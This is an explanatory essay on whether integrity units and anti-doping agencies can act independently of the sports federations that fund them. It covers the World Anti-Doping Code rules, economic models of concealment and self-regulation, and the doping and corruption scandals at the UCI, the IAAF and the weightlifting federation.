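# How independent are integrity units funded by the bodies they police?

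## What is an integrity unit, and who pays for it?

An integrity unit is a body that a sport sets up to deal with doping, match-fixing, corruption or abuse, with some separation from the people who run the sport. The organisation whose athletes and officials the unit polices often funds it. Other industries, from stockbroking to artificial intelligence, have similar arrangements, and all of them raise doubts about whether a body will act against its funders.

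Professional cycling was a clear case of this conflict. The Union Cycliste Internationale (UCI), the sport's world federation, ran the programme that tested riders, but it also depended on star riders for the audiences that attract sponsors and television money. The biggest star around 2000 was Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times and later lost all seven titles for doping. Anyone at the UCI who exposed him would have damaged their own employer. *Independence of the Doping Control Process* (2026), a history by iNADO, the association of national anti-doping agencies, discusses a 2015 report by a commission that the UCI itself had appointed. The commission found that the UCI's leaders were involved in every important anti-doping decision, including operational ones, while staying close to riders under heavy suspicion, especially Armstrong.

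An overseer is any body paid to test, audit, investigate or discipline others, and its funder is whoever pays it. An anti-doping organisation tests athletes and brings cases under the World Anti-Doping Code, international sport's common rules on doping. These organisations include international federations, national anti-doping agencies and the organisers of events such as the Olympic Games. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which governments and the Olympic movement fund in roughly equal parts, writes the Code and monitors compliance with it. A self-regulatory organisation does comparable work in business. An industry creates and funds it to set and enforce rules for member firms. For example, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority polices stockbrokers in the United States.

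An overseer is captured when it serves the interests of those it polices instead of its stated purpose. This can happen without a bribe or an order. For example, an agency is captured if it tests only obscure athletes because testing famous ones causes trouble.

### The path of a doping case

Capture can occur wherever someone has a choice to make, and a single doping case involves many choices. One example is the case of a distance runner who competes internationally and is subject to WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

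An athlete's federation and her national agency can both test her at any time and in any place. Neither can test everybody, so each draws up a testing plan and picks athletes for its registered testing pool, the high-priority group who must report their whereabouts so that testers can find them. These choices probably involve the widest discretion in the whole process, and outsiders see little of them. In India, WADA investigators who opened an inquiry in 2018 found that the national agency had not adequately tested some athletes in its pool. At a world championship, only the federation may order tests at the venue. A national agency that wants to test there must ask the federation's permission. If it is not satisfied with the answer, it can ask WADA, whose decision is final.

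The runner's sample goes to a laboratory that WADA has accredited or approved. The organisation in charge of the case chooses the laboratory and can request analyses beyond the standard menu. If the result is negative, the sample may go into storage. After that, only WADA or the organisation that ordered the test can have it analysed again or allow someone else to do so. WADA can also take possession of any sample without notice.

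If the laboratory finds an anabolic steroid, the organisation that ordered the test normally handles the case. It checks whether the runner had a medical exemption, whether the collectors or the laboratory departed from the standards, and whether the drug could have entered her body by a permitted route. If none of these explains the result, the organisation must notify her and suspend her provisionally.

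An organisation that still wants to drop the case must first ask an outside expert, chosen by WADA's Executive Committee, whether public policy or some other compelling reason justifies an exception. WADA's example is a group of athletes who probably all took in the drug from the same contaminated source. The organisation may disregard the advice, but all bodies with a right of appeal receive a copy. If an appeal then establishes a violation, the organisation must pay the appellants' legal costs and may face proceedings for breaking the Code.

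Otherwise the organisation charges the runner. If she accepts the sanction, the case can end there. If she contests it, a hearing panel decides. The panel may not include anyone who investigated her, or any board member, employee or consultant of the organisation. If the runner, the organisation and WADA all agree, the case can go straight to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, the tribunal in Lausanne that otherwise hears appeals.

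The organisation may announce a pending case but does not have to. Once a finding against the runner is final, the organisation has 20 days to publish her name, the substance and the penalty. If the panel clears her, the matter normally stays confidential unless she agrees to publication.

Any appeal in an international athlete's case goes to the Court of Arbitration for Sport. The athlete, her federation, her national anti-doping agency and WADA can all appeal, as can the International Olympic Committee if the decision could affect the Games. A rival who would inherit her medal has no right to appeal. The arbitrators hear the evidence afresh and do not have to defer to the first decision.

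These appeal rights make WADA and the court a backstop, an outside authority that can act when the overseer does not. WADA can challenge a decision to abandon a positive test or to close an investigation without charges. If an organisation fails to decide a case by a reasonable deadline, WADA can go to the court as if the organisation had cleared the athlete. But the list of decisions open to appeal does not include a failure to order a test. A federation that wanted to protect a star would therefore do best never to collect the sample. WADA runs its own tests only in exceptional circumstances, so it would have to discover the gap by examining the whole testing programme.

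### Ways of paying

*International comparisons of national sport integrity systems* (McNamee and Warners, 2025), a study for the British government, describes two ways international federations have organised integrity work. Athletics, tennis, biathlon, gymnastics and aquatics have units that are "functionally independent though financially dependent" on the sport. Football's FIFA and UEFA and the International Cricket Council keep the work inside the organisation, under its ordinary governance.

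Money reaches overseers by five main routes.

| Route | Example | How the amount is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Annual allocation by a federation | Athletics Integrity Unit | World Athletics, the federation that the unit polices, decides |
| Shared contributions or membership dues | International Tennis Integrity Agency | The professional tours, the international federation and the four Grand Slam tournaments split the cost |
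| Fees for service | International Testing Agency | Each federation or event organiser that hires the agency agrees a price |
| Levy | Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority (United States) | A formula under federal law divides the authority's budget among the racing states |
| Government grant | NADO Vlaanderen (Belgium) | The government allots the money after parliament votes the budget |

A levy here means a compulsory charge on those overseen, set by a rule rather than negotiated. Many overseers have several sources of funding. iNADO reports that most national anti-doping agencies rely on government or lottery money, but some also take money from sports bodies, sponsors or charities. Agencies increasingly sell their services to international federations and event organisers, so an agency's customers can include the federations of the athletes it tests at home.

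The national integrity bodies that McNamee and Warners compared differed widely in budget and staffing. Australia's had £30 million and 158 full-time staff, while Denmark's had £3.5 million and 18.

### The parts of independence

Operational independence is the freedom to decide whom to test, investigate and charge, and how to spend the budget, without interference from funders. An overseer can have some of these powers without the others, so it helps to consider each separately.

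A unit's independence depends partly on who can appoint and dismiss the people in charge. iNADO acknowledges that some national agencies have no governing board and answer directly to a sports minister. Many credible agencies have boards on which sports bodies and governments hold seats. A chief executive with a fixed term and written grounds for dismissal can more easily bring an unpopular case than one the funder can remove at will.

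Controlling a budget involves both setting the total and deciding how to spend it. The funder usually sets the total. WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code Second Draft* would let managers of national agencies decide how to spend their assigned budgets without outside direction, while funders could still audit the accounts and supervise annual plans.

The choice of which cases to pursue is harder to protect with rules, because an honest overseer must be able to drop some. iNADO says an agency should be free to abandon or settle a case when the sample collection was flawed, the evidence is weak or a prosecution would be disproportionate. An agency captured by the body it polices would give the same reasons, so some agencies let outside experts advise on these decisions, or even make them.

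Control of information covers who learns of a suspicion first, who sees the file and who decides what to publish. If the funder can hold back a report, outsiders may never learn of a decision they might have questioned.

The last power is hearing appeals. For national cases that do not go straight to the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne, WADA requires the appeal panel to have "institutional independence", a stricter standard than it sets for the first hearing. Neither the organisation that brought the case nor any national sports body may administer the panel or have any connection with it.

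### Formal and actual independence

An overseer can have all these powers under the rules but few of them in practice. Formal independence is the protection the rules guarantee, while actual independence is how freely the overseer works from day to day. Weak formal protection does not prove interference. Belgium's four anti-doping agencies, for example, depend on public authorities for their budgets. Council of Europe evaluators concluded in 2023 that the agencies were "not structurally independent", but added that this did not necessarily affect their operational independence.

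Actual independence is hard to observe, even during a site visit. A Council of Europe team visited Russia in 2013 to check compliance, and iNADO notes that the team reported none of the kinds of problems that a WADA commission exposed two years later. The commission questioned whether Russia's anti-doping agency was independent of either the government or sports officials.

Researchers have tried to put numbers on the subject. Geeraert (2021), in *National Anti-Doping Governance Observer*, evaluated 11 national agencies with a tool that breaks good governance into 50 principles and scores them through yes-or-no indicators. The principles fall into six dimensions:

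- operational transparency (10 principles)
- anti-doping transparency (9)
- democratic processes (8)
- internal accountability and control (8)
- operational independence (7)
- anti-doping responsibility (8)

Only seven of the 50 principles concern operational independence, so an agency could fail all seven and still meet the other 43. Yes-or-no indicators also suit formal independence better than actual independence, because an assessor can more easily check whether a conflict-of-interest policy exists than whether a minister recently telephoned the agency. Play the Game (2021), the Danish sports-governance organisation that coordinated the project, reports that five national agencies and iNADO advised on the tool, though athletes' representatives also had a say. The tool's developers present it as a starting point for discussion, which seems right.

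Play the Game's *Investigations* judges most of the units that belong to international federations "not sufficiently independent" of their governing bodies. It gives no scores with that judgement, and Play the Game is campaigning for a new international entity to support investigations in sport.

### What the 2027 Code demands, and of whom

WADA has made its independence rule for national agencies more detailed with each recent edition of the Code. The 2015 edition required only that agencies be independent in their operational decisions and activities (May, 2023, *NADO Operational Independence in the World Anti-Doping Code*). The 2021 edition specified independence from sport and government. It also barred anyone helping to run a federation, an Olympic committee or a sports ministry from taking part in an agency's operational decisions.

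The final text of the 2027 Code sets two conditions for a national agency's operational independence. The agency must have enough legal, organisational, procedural or contractual safeguards to prevent undue influence, interference or involvement in its management or operations. It must also keep out anyone with a real or potential conflict of interest, such as a person who helps to manage a national sports body or a government department responsible for sport or anti-doping. iNADO's paper prints a longer, four-part definition that includes the agency's sole right to allocate its budget and staff. The final text mentions budget and staff allocation only in an explanatory comment, as examples of operational activities. A comment in the second draft called for clear terms for appointing and dismissing an agency's management, but neither the final definition nor its comment contains that safeguard.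 The final definition also doesn't give an agency any say over the size of its budget.

International federations have no equivalent duty. In a comment, WADA encourages them to separate anti-doping from the running of the sport "to the extent their resources and structural framework allow". Their hearing panels must be independent, and they may not delegate testing to a national sports body, but the people who plan the tests and decide on charges can still be federation employees who report to its president. The Code protects those decisions from interference by sports officials if the national agency orders the runner's test, but only recommends such protection if her federation orders it.

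iNADO wants the duty to cover federations too, on the ground that the conflict of interest is the same whoever runs the tests. The argument is a good one, although small federations may struggle to pay for a separate unit. It also comes from an interested party. iNADO represents the national agencies, which already carry this duty and which could win business if more federations had to buy their testing from outside.

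National agencies have their own conflict of interest, because they supervise their own country's competitors. Athletes raised this conflict with WADA, and WADA's *Working Group on the Cottier Report Implementation* (2024) recommended that another group study it. Even an agency independent of the sports ministry and the federations may employ people who want their own country to win.

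## How can a funder influence the body it pays, and when would it want to?

A funder can influence an overseer without ordering it to drop a case, because the funder controls things the overseer needs. The overseer's staff can work out which decisions would put those things at risk.

The budget is a funder's most obvious means of influence. A federation that sets its integrity unit's budget each year can cut the amount, or approve it so late that the unit cannot hire investigators for the season. It can give an innocent reason, such as a fall in television income, and the unit's head has no way of knowing whether this is true. A head who suspects that last year's big case caused this year's cut will hesitate over the next big case, even if the two were unrelated.

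The funder may also decide what the unit can investigate. A federation could let its unit investigate athletes and coaches but reserve complaints about senior officials for its own board. The unit would then have no authority to investigate the federation's president, so nobody would need to suppress an investigation.

If the unit head's contract comes up for renewal every two years, the funder can let it lapse without giving a reason, and the successor will learn that displeasing the funder can end the job. A funder that appoints a cautious head may never need to replace anyone.

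Investigators often depend on the funder for evidence such as contracts, payment records and emails. If these arrive late or incomplete, the unit may in good faith close the case for lack of proof. If reports need the funder's approval, the funder can delay them with repeated legal reviews until the public has lost interest. Staff who expect such delays may tone down their reports to get them released.

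Finally, a funder can hire someone else. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) cites research showing that companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report. Some audit firms also charge little for the audit in the hope of selling the client more profitable services later, so they have much more to lose than the audit fee if the client leaves.

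Governments have most of these means of influence over the bodies that oversee them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments, describes "pinch points" at which influence can reach a regulator, including its finances, its leadership, its staff's behaviour and the political cycle. OECD/IDI's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026) reports that many of the national offices that audit governments have limited control of their budgets or limited access to information, even where the law guarantees their independence. Attempts to weaken an office often follow efforts to damage its credibility. Of the main factors that the offices said had strengthened their independence, 58% were informal.

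A regulator inside a ministry can be more independent than one in a separate body, according to *Searching for Real Regulatory Independence* (The Regulatory Review, 2016). This is partly because separating an overseer from a ministry changes little if the ministry still sets the overseer's budget and picks its head.

### When concealment pays

Whether a funder wants to influence the integrity unit it pays depends on how much it would lose if the truth came out.

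A star athlete tests positive. If the federation publishes the result, it loses 10 million in sponsorship and ticket sales. If it hides the result and nobody finds out, it loses nothing. If somebody exposes the cover-up, it loses 40 million in all, because the public now distrusts the federation as well as the athlete.

If publishing costs the federation 10 million and exposure after concealment costs it 40 million, concealing is cheaper on average when the chance of exposure is below 25%. At a 10% chance, concealing costs an average of 4 million, which is 6 million less than publishing. At a 40% chance, it costs an average of 16 million, so publishing is cheaper.

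Now suppose a separate integrity unit makes the decision. The unit does not bear the 10 million. If its budget were safe, it would lose nothing by publishing, and any chance of exposure would be a reason to publish. But the federation may cut the unit's budget if the unit reports the star. Suppose also that an exposed cover-up would cost the unit 4 million in funding. The unit's choice then depends on how large a budget cut it expects for reporting the star.

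| Who decides | Cost of publishing (millions) | 10% chance of exposure | 40% chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federation | 10 | Conceals (average cost 4) | Publishes (concealing would cost 16) |
| Unit that expects no cut | 0 | Publishes (concealing would cost 0.4) | Publishes (concealing would cost 1.6) |
| Unit that expects a cut of 1 million | 1 | Conceals (average cost 0.4) | Publishes (concealing would cost 1.6) |
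| Unit that expects a cut of 2 million | 2 | Conceals (average cost 0.4) | Conceals (average cost 1.6) |

Fear of a 1 million budget cut is enough to make the unit conceal a case whenever the chance of exposure is below 25%, just as the federation would. The threat protects 10 million for the federation cheaply, especially as cutting the budget saves it money. If the unit fears a 2 million cut, it conceals even at a 40% chance of exposure, when the federation would be better off with the truth. Unspoken threats can easily cause this excessive concealment, because a federation that never admits to wanting some cases buried cannot explain which ones it would rather see published.

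The federation can also reduce the chance of exposure by not testing the star at all, since a positive result leaves laboratory records that someone may leak.

### Why organisers might avoid testing

The 10 million in the example is money that fans, sponsors and broadcasters withdraw after a scandal. German public television, for instance, stopped its live coverage of the 2007 Tour de France over a German rider's doping case. *Nobody's Innocent* (Buechel, Emrich and Pohlkamp, 2016) uses a formal model to study how such customers affect testing.

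In the model, an athlete chooses whether to dope, and an organiser, who cannot see that choice, decides whether to test seriously. The customers then stay or leave. They learn of doping only if the organiser catches the athlete, so they cannot tell a clean sport from an untested one. The table gives the payoffs in the researchers' example, with the athlete's first and the organiser's second.

| | Organiser tests | Organiser does not test |
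|---|---|---|
| Athlete dopes, customers stay | 2, 8 | 7, 5 |
| Athlete dopes, customers leave if there is a scandal | 1, 4 | 7, 5 |
| Athlete is clean, customers stay | 8, 6 | 5, 7 |

If customers stay whatever happens, the organiser does better by testing a doped athlete (a payoff of 8, against 5 for not testing) but worse by testing a clean one (6 against 7), because tests cost money. The athlete wants to dope only if there is no test. Each could exploit a predictable choice by the other, so both have to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, the athlete dopes 25% of the time, the rate at which the organiser does equally well by testing or not.

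If the customers leave after a scandal, catching a doper is worth only 4 to the organiser, less than the 5 it gets by not testing. The organiser then does better without tests whether the athlete is doped or clean. The athlete knows this and always dopes. Both end up worse off than if the organiser had tested a clean athlete: the athlete gets 7 instead of 8, and the organiser 5 instead of 6. The customers are no better off. Longer bans would not help, because an organiser that does not test never imposes them.

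When customers suspect hidden doping and sometimes leave without a scandal, the rate falls to about 59%. That is still more than double the rate when customers never leave.

Publishing all test results, including negative ones, could break the pattern, because customers could then leave a sport that does not test. With the example's payoffs, a one-in-four chance that they leave is enough to make the organiser test. But the organiser may still not test. Customers who enjoy the sport and see no scandal would rather keep watching, so the organiser may not believe that they would leave. Buechel and colleagues conclude that publishing the results works reliably only if customers insist on proof of testing.

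The model treats event organisers and anti-doping agencies as a single player, which seriously limits its use as a guide to integrity units. The researchers justify this by arguing that the two have similar interests, or that agencies cannot test seriously without organisers' help. But a separate unit is supposed to have different interests, so the model partly assumes the capture that the unit is meant to prevent. It does explain why a federation might prefer weak testing even if nobody takes a bribe.

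### Why independence may not be enough

In *Credibility and Independence of the World Anti-Doping Agency*, Eber (2002) asks whether athletes would believe a promise of strict testing. Eber borrows a model that economists use for central banks.

A central bank promises low inflation, but once people have set wages and prices on that basis, it could stimulate the economy with a burst of unexpected inflation. In a simple model, the bank tries to minimise π²/2 − b(π − πᵉ), where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expect, and b is how much the bank values the stimulus. Whatever people expect, the bank's best choice is π = b. People foresee this and expect inflation of b, so the bank produces that inflation without getting any stimulus. It would do better if it could bind itself to zero inflation.

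An anti-doping authority has a similar problem. It wants athletes to expect strict enforcement, but when doping cases arise, it is tempted to be lenient so that it can protect the commercial value of events. Athletes anticipate this and dope. The temptation grows the more the authority cares about the money in the sport.

Eber proposes handing the policy to a completely independent WADA, provided that its president either has a very strong aversion to doping or has a pay contract that rewards carrying out the promised level of effort. In the central bank's terms, independence helps if the person in charge has a b close to zero. An independent president who cared as much about revenue as the federations do would make the same choices as them. The power to appoint the head is therefore at least as important as the head's freedom once in office.

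### The threat of a government inspector

In some industries, the government can investigate members itself, as a backstop to self-regulation. In *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005) examine how this affects a self-regulatory organisation that cares only about its members' welfare.

Suppose the members are brokers who invest customers' money. Only the broker sees whether an investment did well, so a dishonest broker can report a poor result and keep the difference. The self-regulator chooses how often to investigate and what penalties to impose. If it investigates often, the fear of a penalty keeps brokers honest. If it seldom investigates, customers instead have to pay a success fee large enough that a broker earns more by reporting a good result than by hiding it.

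Members therefore gain from lax enforcement even if none of them cheats, because it keeps their fees high even though they compete for customers. An outsider who counted fraud cases would find nothing wrong. An earlier version of the work, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty's *The Enforcement Policy of a Self-Regulatory Organization* (2000), shows that the self-regulator might even carry out fewer investigations when they become cheaper. Enforcement gets stricter when customers have better alternatives to dealing with the self-regulator's members.

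If a government acting for customers oversees the self-regulator, it can see how often the self-regulator investigates and add investigations of its own. These would cost more, because the government knows less about the business. Customers would bear the cost and some would leave, which would hurt the members too. The self-regulator's best choice is therefore to investigate just enough that the government adds no investigations.

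Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, turned the model into a laboratory game. In their main version, an investigation costs the self-regulator 10 and the government 40, and each can investigate 0%, 32% or 67% of suspicious reports. With no government in the game, the self-regulator would choose 32%, for a payoff of 17 to itself and 7 to customers. With the government moving second, the choices look like this:

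| Self-regulator investigates | Government's best reply | Self-regulator's payoff | Customers' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 8 | 6 |
| 32% | 32% | 10 | 9 |
| 67% | 0% | 11 | 13 |

The self-regulator now does best at 67%, and the government never has to act. The experiment's participants behaved broadly as the model predicted. The self-regulator's advantage is narrow, though, at 11 against 10. In two of the researchers' eight sets of costs and success rates, the self-regulator does better by choosing the lower rate and leaving the rest to the government.

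The good outcome also requires the government to know how often the self-regulator really investigates. Van Koten (2018), in *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*, considers a self-regulator that can announce strict checks and then not carry them out. The government has no reason to trust the announcement, so it investigates anyway, and the self-regulator leaves all the investigating to the government. With the payoffs above, this leads to the first row of the table, which is worse for both sides than the last row. Experiments also supported this prediction. Van Koten suggests a fairly light remedy, in which the government checks whether the self-regulator does what it announced and penalises it if not.

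A sports federation could likewise announce a strict testing plan and not carry it out, and WADA's right of appeal does not cover tests that were never done.

### Bias without a decision to conceal

The players in these models act knowingly. Moore and colleagues argue that most auditors who go easy on a client do so without realising it, and believe their judgements are fair. They call this process "moral seduction".

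Researchers have imagined an auditor who lets a client use an accounting method at the very edge of the rules. A year later the client goes slightly further, and objecting would cast doubt on the auditor's earlier decision. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping that the client will correct it before the next audit. By the fourth year, the two are working together to hide what happened. This sequence is a hypothesis, but it rests on a good deal of psychological research. People look harder for flaws in evidence they dislike, and they tend to stand by their own earlier choices. They are also more willing to approve someone else's slanted proposal than to make one themselves, and an auditor's job is to approve accounts that managers have drawn up.

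An experimental study supports the claim that the bias is sincere. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) compared people's public statements with their private judgements. Affiliation with an interested party swayed both, even when participants had clear incentives to be objective. If they had been lying to please their side, their private judgements should have been more accurate than their public statements.

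There is less evidence that who pays biases auditors in real audits. In 2006 Moore and colleagues acknowledged that there was only indirect evidence on whether clients' power to hire and fire auditors harms audit quality. Studies of whether consulting fees bias auditors had conflicting results.

If the theory is right, penalties for cover-ups will do less than the worked example implies. Raising the cost of an exposed cover-up from 40 million to 80 million would lower a calculating federation's threshold from 25% to 12.5%, but it would have little effect on a case manager who sincerely accepts a star's story about a contaminated supplement. Such a manager also leaves no incriminating email. Moore and colleagues would rather change the auditor's situation, for example by making companies switch audit firms on a fixed schedule, so that the new firm has no past decisions to defend.

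### The case for self-regulation

Defenders of self-regulation can point out that funders profit from credibility, because sponsors pay for a contest that people believe in. A federation that expects to exist for decades will also face more than one case, and it can lose money by hiding them all even if it would gain by hiding just one. Suppose, with the same invented figures, that it hides five positive tests, each with a 10% chance of exposure, and that exposing one exposes the rest. The chance of exposure is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Hiding all five therefore costs about 82 million on average (41% of 200 million), while publishing them costs 50 million.

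Self-regulators can also usually investigate more cheaply than governments, Van Koten notes, because they have more information and understand it better. Anti-doping rules alone run to hundreds of pages, and a government inspector new to the sport might miss what a former team doctor would notice. In the laboratory game above, everyone did best when the self-regulator did all the investigating, as long as the government's threat was real.

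An overseer has to get its money from someone, and other funders have interests too. A government may want medals or an election year without scandal, and a sponsor has its own business to protect. iNADO argues that an agency owes its funders an account of how it spends their money, and that this does not harm its independence. An overseer that answered to nobody could waste its budget or pursue weak cases, and outsiders would struggle to stop it. Even Moore and colleagues, who strongly criticize the audit industry, accept that removing every conflict of interest would cost far too much.

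The weight of the argument from credibility depends on who gains and when. A federation may last a century, but a president who saves 10 million now may have left before the truth comes out. Audit firms have the same problem, because a firm's reputation depends on all its clients while a partner's career may depend on one. A self-regulator's members can also gain at their customers' expense. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007), in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, show that a self-regulator's investigations can displace the penalties that customers would otherwise impose on firms with bad records.

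Researchers also disagree about what to do while the evidence is incomplete. The accounting scholar Mark Nelson argued for trusting the auditing profession and collecting more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was the greater risk. They added that the industry had used arguments like Nelson's to defend a system profitable for auditors. Their reply is stronger for cheap reforms than for expensive ones. Some reforms are cheap, since a federation can keep paying for its integrity unit without choosing the unit's head, approving its reports or renegotiating its budget every year.

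## What went wrong when sports federations policed themselves?

For many years cycling, athletics, weightlifting and biathlon had no integrity unit that made its own decisions. Their presidents could affect doping cases personally or through people they had chosen, so they didn't need to threaten a unit's budget.

### Cycling

In the 1990s the UCI gave its anti-doping work to a commission of three, but one member, a doctor named Lon Schattenberg, did most of it. He decided at which races to test riders and reviewed the positive results. An outside lawyer, Philippe Verbiest, handled charges and appeals. Marty, Nicholson and Haas (2015), the members of a later commission that the UCI appointed after Armstrong's fall, interviewed 174 people for their *Report to the President of the Union Cycliste Internationale*. Interviewees repeatedly told them that neither Schattenberg nor Verbiest took an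 important decision without the consent of Hein Verbruggen, the UCI's president until 2005.

Verbruggen's successor, Pat McQuaid, gave the anti-doping staff direct instructions, for example on which riders to test and when to open a case. Yet most of them thought their unit was "rather independent". So asking an overseer's staff whether anyone interferes with them may reveal little.

The UCI tried to contain doping more than to catch dopers. Schattenberg saw the pursuit of cheats as a witch hunt and focused on protecting riders' health. Testers would tell riders they had to give a sample and then leave them unattended, giving them time to avoid a positive result. However, Marty and colleagues credit the UCI with adopting new tests early and doing more than many other federations.

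The best-documented violation that the UCI let pass occurred at the 1999 Tour de France. Four of Armstrong's samples contained a corticosteroid, an anti-inflammatory drug allowed only in certain forms, such as a skin cream. Under the UCI's rules, a rider who did not declare the drug when giving the sample committed a violation, even if he produced a prescription later. Armstrong had declared nothing. According to witnesses, senior UCI officials advised his team to produce a medical certificate, and the UCI accepted a backdated one. Its lawyer argued at the time that an excusable lapse of memory should not lead to a doping sanction. In all, 26 riders tested positive for corticosteroids at that Tour, and Schattenberg accepted certificates from all of them.

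In 2005 the French newspaper *L'Équipe* reported that a laboratory had found EPO, a hormone that boosts red blood cell production, in samples Armstrong had given in 1999. The UCI announced an independent investigation by a Dutch lawyer, Emile Vrijman. According to Canadian Cycling Magazine's *Cycling Independent Reform Commission report*, McQuaid sent Vrijman a fax restricting the inquiry to the "formal irregularities" behind the newspaper's story. Armstrong's lawyer then wrote substantial passages of the draft, including criticism of WADA and the French laboratory. The UCI never acknowledged this. *The Vrijman report*, on verbruggen.ch, gives Verbruggen's side and disputes that the UCI limited Vrijman to procedural questions.

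The UCI made another exception when Armstrong came out of retirement. A returning rider had to be available for testing for six months before competing, which ruled Armstrong out of the Tour Down Under, an Australian race in January 2009. McQuaid told Armstrong's team this on 2 October 2008, but four days later he decided to let Armstrong ride, against the advice of UCI staff. The same day, Armstrong agreed to enter the Tour of Ireland, which he rode for free. McQuaid's brother was the race's project director. Marty and colleagues found no direct evidence of a deal. McQuaid was also under political pressure from Australia, where politicians had planned a big event around Armstrong's visit.

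The US Anti-Doping Agency, a body outside the UCI, brought Armstrong down. In October 2012 it published its case against him, with sworn statements from former teammates. The UCI had threatened to challenge the agency's right to handle the case. The UCI changed presidents in 2013 and set up the Marty commission in January 2014.

Two of the former teammates, Tyler Hamilton and Floyd Landis, had said that Armstrong told them the UCI made a positive test from the 2001 Tour de Suisse disappear. Marty and colleagues concluded that there was no positive test. The laboratory tested three of Armstrong's samples from that race for EPO and considered two strongly suspicious, but their readings of 75.1% and 70% were below the 80% required for a positive result. Armstrong gave the UCI $25,000 in May 2002 and $100,000 in January 2007, partly for a blood-testing machine. The commission found no evidence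 linking either payment to a cover-up, but thought the UCI was unwise to take money from a rider under suspicion.

The UCI's motive seems to have been commercial. A drug scandal had badly damaged the Tour in 1998, and the UCI's leaders saw an American cancer survivor as the ideal person to revive the sport and bring it to a new continent. Marty and colleagues stop short of saying that the leaders knowingly let doping continue, but Tygart, in *Statement from USADA CEO Travis T. Tygart*, accused them of an "intentional failure to enforce the anti-doping rules". Tygart's reading seems closer to the evidence on the 1999 certificate, because UCI officials asked for a document that, under their own rules, they had to disregard.

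### Athletics

Lamine Diack of Senegal led World Athletics, then called the International Association of Athletics Federations (IAAF), from 1999 to 2015. The IAAF's anti-doping department had its own procedures, which Diack had to bypass.

In November 2011 Diack put his legal adviser, Habib Cissé, in charge of Russian athletes' biological passport cases. A biological passport is a record of an athlete's blood values over time, which can reveal doping without a positive drug test. Pound, McLaren and Younger knew of no other country whose cases had a special manager (*The Independent Commission Report #2*, a 2016 investigation for WADA). Cissé asked the department's staff for a list of the 23 pending Russian cases. According to press accounts of Diack's questioning by French investigators, Cissé was supposed to take the names to Valentin Balakhnichev and discuss an arrangement. Balakhnichev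 was president of the Russian athletics federation and treasurer of the IAAF.

The IAAF then delayed the Russian cases, and athletes paid to avoid suspension. DW's *Ex-head of World Athletics Lamine Diack dies* puts the total at €3.2 million and reports that some of these athletes competed at the 2012 London Olympics. The marathon runner Liliya Shobukhova, who had paid, later got €300,000 back through a company named Black Tidings. Diack explained the special treatment by telling staff that commitments to Russia had tied his hands. Pound and colleagues describe the staff as hard-working but rather naive.

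The scheme began to unravel in December 2014, when the German broadcaster ARD aired a documentary about doping in Russian athletics. In response, WADA set up the commission under Richard Pound, its former president. The commission found evidence of crimes and took it to Interpol, which put the commission in touch with the French authorities. The IAAF's own ethics commission also deserves some credit, because it had been examining the conduct of Diack's son, Papa Massata Diack, since April 2014, before the broadcast, but it took 21 months to ban him for life.

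On 16 September 2020, a Paris court convicted six men, the first time a French court had convicted anyone of corruption inside an international sports governing body. The sentences below come from the Parquet national financier's *Communiqué de presse du procureur de la République financier* (2021), and the later developments from Lamtoro News, Dawn's *Diack's son to face new trial* (2024) and Seneweb's *Russian Doping and Corruption in Athletics*.

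| Defendant | Role | Sentence in 2020 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamine Diack | IAAF president | 4 years in prison, 2 of them suspended; €500,000 fine | Died in 2021, which ended the case |
| Papa Massata Diack | IAAF marketing consultant | 5 years in prison; €1 million fine | France's highest court ordered a new appeal trial in 2024 |
| Habib Cissé | Adviser to the president | 3 years in prison, 2 of them suspended; €100,000 fine | Also due for a new appeal trial |
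| Gabriel Dollé | Head of the IAAF's anti-doping department | 2 years, suspended; €140,000 fine | Died in 2021, which ended the case |
| Valentin Balakhnichev | IAAF treasurer and Russian federation president | 3 years in prison | Did not appeal |
| Alexei Melnikov | Russian national team coach | 2 years in prison | Did not appeal |

The Paris appeal court postponed the new trial of Papa Massata Diack and Cissé to December 2025 to give their lawyers time to prepare.

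How far the corruption spread beyond these men is less certain. GBH's *World Anti-Doping Agency Report Slams Track and Field's Governing Body* (2016) quotes the WADA commission's finding that some members of the IAAF's ruling council "could not have been unaware" that rules were not being enforced. According to Sports Litigation Alert's *WADA Independent Commission Details Breakdown of Governance Structures within IAAF*, the commission was less critical about a separate accusation, that the IAAF had neglected suspicious blood tests in general. These findings could both be right, because a department can handle ordinary cases properly while the president takes the valuable ones away from it.

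### Weightlifting and biathlon

In February 2011 Tamás Aján, the Hungarian president of the International Weightlifting Federation, told about 450 sports leaders and officials that corruption tainted important appointments in every sports organisation, but nobody seems to have investigated promptly. Jens Sejer Andersen, the founder of Play the Game, was in the audience and recalls the speech in a foreword to Geeraert and van Eekeren's *Good Governance in Sport*.

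In January 2020 ARD broadcast allegations that Aján's federation had covered up doping and misused money. The federation hired Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor who had served on WADA's athletics commission, to investigate. In June McLaren reported that he had found 40 hidden positive tests in the federation's records and could not account for more than $10 million. National federations had paid doping fines to Aján personally, in cash, so he was collecting money for doping cases that he was also in a position to cover up. McLaren blamed Aján's autocratic leadership for keeping the board ignorant of how the federation worked. Aján, who had resigned in April, denied wrongdoing. The Court of Arbitration for Sport banned him for life in 2022.

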